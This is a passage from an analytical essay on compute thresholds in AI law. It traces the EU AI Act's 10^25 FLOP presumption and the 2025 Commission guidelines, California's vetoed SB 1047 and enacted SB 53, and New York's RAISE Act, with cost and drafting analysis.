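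A provider can rebut the presumption in its notification. In the *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that delays its risk assessment until it has an answer risks breaching them.

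EU lawmakers had used this kind of procedure before. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, similarly lets a company contest its classification as a "gatekeeper". Under the Digital Services Act, which covers content on online platforms, a company has to go to court to contest its classification.

The relative definition makes a rebuttal easier to argue as time passes. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 is probably well behind the best, so its provider has a fair case for rebuttal under the plain wording of Article 3. But providers have to make that case separately for each model, and Commission staff have to read it.

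Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. Openly licensed models lose the paperwork exemptions they have in the lower tier. These duties don't limit the size of the models a company can train. Like Biden's reporting rule, the European threshold determines which models face extra requirements, but the European requirements are more expensive to meet.

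### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its reach. The Spanish draft's figure of 10,000 business users remains in the annex as a sign of reach, alongside the number of registered end-users.

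The Commission can correct for models that are more capable than their compute implies, which reduces the harm from using a crude threshold. But this depends on the Commission noticing those models, because providers just below the threshold have no duty comparable to the notification required of those above it.

Regulators might infer a model's training compute from its performance. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Epoch AI used a similar method for *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, searching for undeclared large models whose benchmark scores were at least as good as those of the weaker models known to exceed 10^25. This inference becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, since a high score may then come from a better method rather than more compute. That matters less for designation, because the power to designate is meant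 to cover small models that perform like frontier ones.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. Unlike the American figure, though, 10^25 was not written as a placeholder.

### The July 2025 guidelines

The Act gives no number for the lower tier. It describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In spring 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, began looking for a test that was easier to apply. In a working document summarised in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, it proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text or images and took more than 10^22 FLOP to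 train. The AI Office acknowledged in the same document that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The final guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, raised the threshold for general-purpose models tenfold to 10^23 and covered models that generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it may still qualify if it is general enough, and one above it may be too specialised to count. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives transcription, weather forecasting and gaming as examples of specialised uses. Biden's order coincidentally used the same 10^23 for biological models, but a model that handles only DNA sequences would not be general-purpose under the EU guidelines.

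The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP on the grounds that developers typically use about that much to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. That figure is high for text models. By the six-operations formula, a billion-parameter model reaches it only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1, which is 405 times larger. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes two of the eight models the Commission worked through. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. The other has one billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10^23, nearly nine times as much, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to a model's tier.

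Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The spring draft had instead set fixed thresholds, a third of 10^22 for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk, and the AI Office knew of no existing modification that would reach the higher one.

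The one-third limit leaves room for large modifications. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself, without becoming a provider. If another company had done the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero, it would also have stayed under the limit. The rule protects the many firms that adapt models with little compute, as the Commission intended, but it rests on the assumption that a large change in ability needs a large amount of compute. On its face, the rule also does not add up the compute used by several companies that each modify the model a little.

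The Commission counts the compute used to produce earlier weights, so the original model's compute also counts toward a quantised copy, which stores the same weights in a less precise number format. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the rule also covers distilled models. That seems too broad, since the Commission's annex exempts the parent model's training. Erben and colleagues had warned that any such list of what counts would encourage developers to design training methods that formally comply but avoid the count in practice, and distillation is the obvious candidate.

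The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's staff were able to raise their own figure of 10^22 tenfold after a month's consultation, but they cannot do the same with 10^25, because it is in the Act.

### DeepSeek and the pressure to raise the line

Clark had predicted in March 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than its lawmakers expected. He pointed out that many firms had already spent over $10 million on a training run, and guessed that a recent model from the French company Mistral was above the threshold.

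By early 2025 the Commission was saying much the same. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with a model that performed nearly as well as the leading ones and that it claimed to have trained for a fraction of the usual cost. For *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Pinsent Masons asked the Commission what this meant for the threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that large numbers of models were probably above 10^25 and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He thought the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it.

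Regnier's two developments call for opposite corrections, because the Commission should raise the line if too many models are above it but lower it if capable models can be trained with less compute. Pinsent Masons noted that politics favoured raising it. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the extra rules for general-purpose models in his report on Europe's competitiveness, the American vice-president JD Vance was attacking EU technology rules, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to cut red tape.

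Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator would do better to examine the ten to twenty most advanced models properly. They suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A tied threshold would not need a committee to update it, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest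 run, which leading developers often do not disclose.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, urged the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds altogether. They argued that EU technology law usually avoids favouring one technical method over another, and that a single count of operations does favour one. They also argued that distillation and small specialised models make the count a worse guide to risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the outcome, supported the project behind the paper, but the argument does not depend on their support. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, had made a similar complaint about neutrality and also doubted that the Commission could audit the figures it received.

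### Raise it or leave it

How the threshold should change depends mostly on its purpose. If it should follow the frontier, as the definition of high-impact capabilities implies, it would have to rise from 10^25 in December 2023 to about 7 × 10^26 in December 2026 to keep the same distance from the largest runs, assuming the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured. If it should instead keep covering every model as capable as a 10^25 model was in 2023, it would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 over the same period, assuming better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Both figures extrapolate rough trends, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so no compromise between them would serve either purpose.

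The Act's wording supports moving the threshold with the frontier, and so does the Commission, whose question-and-answer page describes the power to amend the threshold as a way to "single out the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves". On that reading the figure is already too low, and the presumption becomes less accurate each year it stays unchanged. It covers more and more models that are not among the most advanced, from companies that now need only a few million dollars of chip time to reach 10^25, and the Commission has limited staff to assess them. Erben and colleagues add that society adapts, so an ability that was alarming in 2023 may be manageable later.

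The argument for leaving the figure alone is partly that companies know more about their models than the Commission does. If the threshold is too low, a company can use that knowledge to ask for an exemption, but if it is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous models below it without being notified of them. A wrongly included company loses some money and time, while a missed model could do serious harm, so it is reasonable to err on the low side. A model trained with 10^25 operations today is also more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, and it does not become safer because a competitor has built a larger one. Companies that have planned around the figure benefit if it does not change.

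Those are good reasons not to keep raising the threshold as the frontier advances. They are weaker against a single move to 10^26, because the Commission could still designate particular models below it. The Act would then rely much more on designation, though, and a Commission that is slow to amend the number may be equally slow to designate models. On the Act's own terms, raising the figure is the better choice, provided the AI Office monitors the models just below it.

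### Where the revision stands

The Commission has been slow. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. According to the note, the Commission moved work on the criteria for systemic risk to a list of lower priorities. If the Commission keeps to that order, it will revise the threshold before it improves the criteria that the threshold stands in for.

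In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite calls from experts and governments. He wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. Parliament and the Council then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) identifies the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems as the most significant change, alongside new bans and stronger enforcement tools. The Omnibus does not appear to have changed the compute threshold, which as of December 2026 still appears to be the figure that negotiators agreed three years earlier. Meanwhile, an American proposal has adopted the same figure.

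The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Until then, its officials had relied on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes their plan to continue these and to use formal powers where discussion fails. In late August the officials sent requests for information about safety and security measures. By October they were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean that it has found a violation.

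No designation of a model below the threshold is publicly known, nor is any successful rebuttal by a provider above it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually become public, but a rebuttal could succeed without any announcement. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so GPT-4, the only model that experts in 2023 thought was above the threshold, will be among the last the rules reach.

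## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed his executive order. To define the models his bill covered, he used the order's threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. He also took the order's description of a large computing cluster, but left out its lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models.

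Wiener's bill could have stopped developers from building a model, whereas Biden's order asked them for information. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have barred a developer from starting to train a covered model while an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting criminally by itself, or something comparably bad. A developer that could not rule out beforehand that its model could cause such harm would also have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, follow a written safety protocol and certify its compliance to a new state office every year.

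Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill, and trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Legislators amended it ten times between March and August. They kept the 10^26 figure each time but changed most of the rest of the definition.

| | 7 February | 16 April | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million |
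| Other models with similar performance | Covered | Covered, with a 2024 model as the yardstick | Not covered |
| Models made by fine-tuning a covered model | Outside the main duties | Outside the main duties | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if these cost more than $10 million |
| Way out for harmless models | Developer must check whether it can rule out dangerous abilities | Developer may claim a "limited duty exemption" on the same grounds | None |
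| Who can change the compute figure | The Legislature | The Legislature | A state agency, from 2027 |
| When the bill forbids a model | Before training and before release | Before release, and possibly before training | Before use or release |

### The equivalence clause

The February version of the bill also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" to one above the threshold. Developers would have measured this on common benchmarks, following industry practice and the views of standards bodies. A model that fell short on one benchmark would still have been covered if its general capability was similar.

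Wiener had tightened the wording by April. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its developer used enough compute to expect performance similar to or better than that of a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations.

Because the clause used a 2024 model as its benchmark, the compute threshold would have fallen as algorithms improved. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, matching a mid-2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take only about 10^25 by January 2027. California's threshold would have fallen to the European one without a vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that 10^26 might soon be too high and that the clause would keep the bill applying to models powerful enough to cause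 critical harm.

The February draft mistakenly attached "in 2024" to the 10^26 test. Read literally, this meant that a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2025 would meet only the performance test. The phrase was still there in March, but according to the committee's analysis it was a leftover that Wiener had agreed to delete.

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year. In its analysis, the committee agreed that the clause lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to make it clearer which models were included.

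The yardstick was also hard to apply because it was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and no publicly available model had reached that size by September of that year. A developer would have had to estimate from scaling trends how an unreleased model would score, then predict whether its own untrained model would match it. Developers claiming an exemption would have had to certify their reasons under penalty of perjury, so a vague boundary would have put them at legal risk.

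Some of these problems were fixable. Once models of the right size existed, a state office could have published reference scores each year and replaced benchmarks as they became too easy. The clause also had an advantage over the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, because it would have kept covering a model after a competitor built a better one.

The clause disappeared between 16 April and 5 June. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reproduces the 5 June text with the committee's proposed changes marked. The 5 June text covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million.

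### The $100 million test

The equivalence clause would have extended the bill to models trained with less compute as methods improved, whereas the cost test excluded cheap models however capable they became. By about now, the equivalence clause would have covered a model trained with 10^25 operations, which costs roughly $3–4 million in chip time.

The cost test was politically useful. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes it as a way to exclude models developed by small companies. The Assembly committee's analysis, responding to what it called misconceptions about the bill, stressed that the duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power.

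The two conditions were roughly equivalent at first. The law firm Foley wrote of the July version that training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. But the Assembly committee foresaw that a 10^26 run might one day cost less than that, and that the Legislature might then have to change the dollar figure.

How soon that happens depends on the starting price. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the trend that Heim and Koessler cite, then a run that costs C today falls below $100 million after

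2.1 × log₂(C / $100 million) years.

The starting prices below are Clark's estimates from March 2024, doubled for 16-bit arithmetic.

| How the 10^26 operations are priced | Cost in March 2024 | Falls below $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | $69 million | Already below |
| 8-bit, with failed attempts | $104 million | May 2024 |
| 16-bit | $139 million | March 2025 |
| 16-bit, with failed attempts | $208 million | Mid-2026 |

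The bill counted the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices when training began, so failed attempts probably would not have counted. That leaves the estimates of $69 million and $139 million. If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have taken effect in January 2025. Under the higher estimate, the 10^26 threshold would then have determined coverage for about three months, and under the lower estimate it never would have.

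After that, the effective threshold would have been the amount of compute $100 million could buy. At the October 2026 estimate of $30–40 million for 10^26 operations, that is about 3 × 10^26 operations. On the same trend, the threshold would reach 10^27 around the start of 2030, or slightly sooner because the bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation from 2026.

The bill would still have covered the leading models, because the compute used in frontier training runs has grown much faster than the compute $100 million buys, which rises only about 1.4-fold a year. It would have done worse at tracking danger, because better chips and methods would eventually have let developers train a model with any given ability for less than $100 million.

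The cost test also made coverage depend on details that have little to do with risk. In March 2024, two companies could have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, one in 8-bit for about $83 million and the other in 16-bit for about $167 million. The bill would have covered only the second company's model. Because developers would have assessed the cost themselves, a company near the threshold would also have had some room to choose a favorable price.

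### Fine-tuned models

A developer can also make a dangerous model by training an existing one further. The 5 June text treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original's compute. Later that month the Assembly replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, and anyone who used more than that for fine-tuning would be responsible for the resulting model. The fixed figure is 30% of the compute for an original trained with 10^26 operations and 3% for one trained with 10^27.

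The Assembly committee doubted that either figure suited the problem. It cited leaked specifications, which it called possibly unreliable, that said OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Although a tiny fraction of the original training compute could change a model's behavior, the bill made the original developer answer for changes that others made with almost a third of that compute. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

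Legislators then added a cost test for fine-tuned models as well. The final text, which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Clark's 8-bit price, that much compute cost about $21 million in March 2024, and the cost would have fallen below $10 million around the middle of 2026.

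The $10 million condition also appears in the definition of a "covered model derivative", the modified copies for which the original developer stayed responsible. The definition includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless they also combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting error, since the June draft had no cost condition here. The gap affected nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, though the bill's requirement that courts construe it liberally might have been enough to close it.

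### The power to reset the number

Without the equivalence clause, the bill needed another way to keep up with better methods. The Assembly committee thought 10^26 could turn out to be too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless in five years, when the regulator would be too busy with much larger models to read about them.

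The bill's solution was to let a state body change the figure by regulation. The final bill required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The committee's version required each update to reflect technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and to identify the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. If the agency missed the deadline, 10^26 would have stayed in place until it acted. Inside Global Tech compared this power to the Commerce Department's under Biden's order.

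But the agency could not change the dollar amounts. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 or even 10^24 would not have covered any more models, because models of that size cost far less than $100 million to train. Raising it would have made a difference only if the new threshold exceeded the compute that $100 million buys. So the agency could narrow the bill's coverage but could not widen it once prices had fallen. The equivalence clause had provided a way to do that.

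The committee removed the exemption for harmless models at the same time. Opponents had called it a catch-22 because a developer had to judge a model's abilities before the model existed. The committee reasoned instead that the bill assumed advanced models were inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so exempting some of them made little sense. Until then, a developer whose model exceeded the 10^26 threshold could avoid the full set of duties by showing that the model was no more capable than one known to be safe. Afterwards, those duties applied to every model that met the size and cost tests.

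By August, some of those duties were lighter and others heavier. The bill no longer banned the start of training, but it forbade using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a published safety protocol, a shutdown capability and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. The attorney general could hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

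### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made much the same argument in the spring.

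Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

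Wiener had already answered the point about size. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, he argued that current models showed warning signs but did not yet have hazardous abilities, and that nobody could rule out such abilities in a much larger model without testing it. The threshold determined who had to test. The campaign's website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the models above the threshold as substantially more powerful than any that existed, and the precautions as basic. He called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a statement quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

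This is a good answer to the charge that the bill burdened innovation in general, since very few companies could spend $100 million on one training run. It is a weaker answer to the point about small models, because exempting them to protect small companies does not make them safe. Still, a law that misses some dangerous models can be worth having for the ones it covers, and the gap Newsom described is a reason to add a rule for small models. He could have asked for a lower threshold for biological models, as in Biden's order, to address one specialized danger.

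Newsom suggested judging systems by how people use them, but in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers cannot enforce limits on use once a dangerous system exists. A test based on use suits hiring software much better than the harms in Wiener's bill, because someone who wants to build a weapon decides how to use the system and will not register that use as high-risk.

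### The number or the duties

On its face, the veto message rejects using compute and cost to decide which models to regulate, but accepts most of the bill's requirements. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not mention 10^26 or propose another figure.

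Newsom's reasons for the veto do not fit well with the view that he mainly objected to the bill's crude compute threshold. Legislators had written two provisions that would have eased his complaints, then removed both after industry objected. The equivalence clause would have covered smaller general models that performed like large ones, and the other provision would have exempted large models without dangerous abilities. Neither would have satisfied him entirely, since a specialized model may do badly on general benchmarks and a capable model may be used for trivial tasks. But if the threshold had been his main objection, he could have asked legislators to restore both provisions.

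The complaint about basic functions also matters only because of the obligations attached to the threshold. If a developer above 10^26 had merely had to file a report, it would hardly have mattered that its model was used mostly to summarize emails. But the bill would have required the developer to pay for audits and maintain a shutdown capability, and would have exposed it to lawsuits from the attorney general.

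A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations but attaches lighter duties to it. He may have changed his mind about thresholds in between. The simpler explanation is that he thought a model's size justified asking its developer for information but not imposing the obligations in SB 1047.

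## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on regulating advanced AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group devoted a chapter to which developers a law should cover, the question on which Newsom had faulted SB 1047, but it did not back a particular bill.

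### Four things a law could measure

The working group sorted thresholds by what they measure and found a precedent for each kind in other areas of law.

| What the threshold measures | Precedent | The working group's view for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its staff or revenue | American workplace-safety rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records | "Generally undesirable" |
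| What the model cost to make, including its training compute | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Should not be used alone |
| What the model can do, as shown by tests | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but nobody has settled which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | EU law puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but the developer of an open model may not know who uses it |

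The group generally advised matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If it worries about misuse, it can test what models are able to do.

This advice is hard to follow because test results come only after training, and evidence of a model's impact comes only after release. A law cannot sensibly regulate how a company handles its training data if the company learns only after release that the law applies. However, outsiders can rerun a test of dangerous abilities, while checking a compute figure requires some way of monitoring the developer's machines. The group pointed to an earlier New York rule on AI that may have failed because companies decided for themselves whether it covered them.

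Most of the group's criticisms of training compute were familiar by 2025. A newer one was that developers were shifting compute from training to inference, the operations a finished model performs while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. The group concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, worked best as an easy first filter to find developers who might deserve a closer look. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to update the number or replace the measure.

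### How SB 53 was narrowed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted many of the group's recommendations, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a 16 July hearing. The bill dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models and relied on disclosure instead.

The July draft used compute to determine which companies it covered. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The duties applied to all of that developer's foundation models, whatever their size. A developer could leave some models out of its safety protocol, but had to explain how it had decided that they posed no material catastrophic risk. A company with one model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations and a distilled copy trained on 5 × 10^24 would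 have had to account for both.

The draft also required the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer every year, starting in 2027. The committee's staff expected that the new definitions could use model capabilities or money in place of compute, the kind of flexibility the working group had asked for. But the attorney general could not have used this power to regulate poorer developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for it to act.

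At the July hearing Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for a transparency law. The committee's staff presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's doubts that compute predicts risk, but a company's revenue predicts risk no better than compute does. The test does protect start-ups from paperwork, which was the committee's other reason for it.

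Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns". The amendments exempted models below the compute threshold from the duties, removed the attorney general's power to change the definition, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also raised the revenue test to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

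Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames tech industry lobbying. The committee's account broadly supports this, although it does not link particular changes to particular lobbyists. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, while Anthropic supported it. One change instead broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

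Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), a law-firm blog post, calls it the first American legislation to use a compute threshold. Biden's earlier executive order also used one, but it was not legislation.

### What the law counts

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The statute contains no test of what the model can do, how much it cost or how many people use it.

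SB 53 thus excludes specialized models. A model trained only on DNA sequences does not qualify, however many operations its developer uses, because its training data is not broad. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not cover them.

The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Including later training matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning adds a fifth of that, the proportion DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 and the model is exempt. If it adds half, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the law applies. A company that keeps updating one model may also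 cross the threshold with a minor release.

California's statute does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts unless the data is publicly accessible. The statute's list of what the total "shall include" may not be exhaustive, so a court could count this compute too.

The definition of a frontier developer seems to leave a gap when companies build on one another's models. To qualify, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough compute on a model to meet the 10^26 test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and a second company trains it further with another 9 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.8 × 10^26, but on a literal reading neither company used enough to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. The same wording sensibly keeps a small firm from counting as a frontier developer when it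 fine-tunes somebody else's very large model.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October, after SB 53 became law, that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below it. Yet the committee's September analysis had named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Its staff were using "frontier" in the ordinary sense, for the most capable models of the day, although the bill defined the word by training compute.

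### The yearly review

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update them. Only the Legislature can change them. Under SB 1047 a state agency would have reset the compute figure by regulation, and under the July draft of SB 53 the attorney general would have done so.

Under the statute, the department should aim for a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which means following the largest training runs rather than a fixed level of danger. If those runs have kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the threshold would have to rise to about 6 × 10^26 by the January deadline to stay as close to them as it was when Newsom signed the bill. The Legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the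 frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

The department can recommend a measure other than compute, as the working group wanted. But it must favor definitions that meet three criteria from the working group's chapter: developers can apply them early, developers can apply them easily, and outsiders can check them. The first two criteria strongly favor numbers such as compute and last year's revenue. The need for outside checks gives capability tests some advantage, but probably not enough to replace a figure that other laws now share.

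The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that this is consistent with the Act's purposes. Biden's definition was no longer in force when the Act passed. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would override state AI laws entirely, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### New York, Illinois and a ballot measure

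New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, the same two conditions as SB 1047. The definition also included any model distilled from one of those at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

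The distillation clause was a serious attempt to address a known weakness of a plain 10^26 test, which does not cover a cheaply distilled copy of a large model. At the October 2026 estimate of $3–4 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million buys about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, so New York would have regulated some distilled models close to the European threshold.

But the Act's company test weakened the clause. The Act imposed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that had trained a large model had nearly always spent that much, so its distilled copies were covered too. A company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million, and had trained nothing else of that kind, had no duties. The clause would have stopped a big company from escaping regulation by releasing only the small version of its model, but it would not have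 covered the cheap imitators that people usually have in mind when they worry about distillation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's law. The revised Act dropped the $100 million training-cost condition and adopted California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for the company. It still differs from California's law in some ways, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

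| | SB 53 after the July 2025 hearing | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Any foundation model of a covered company | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a distilled copy costing over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
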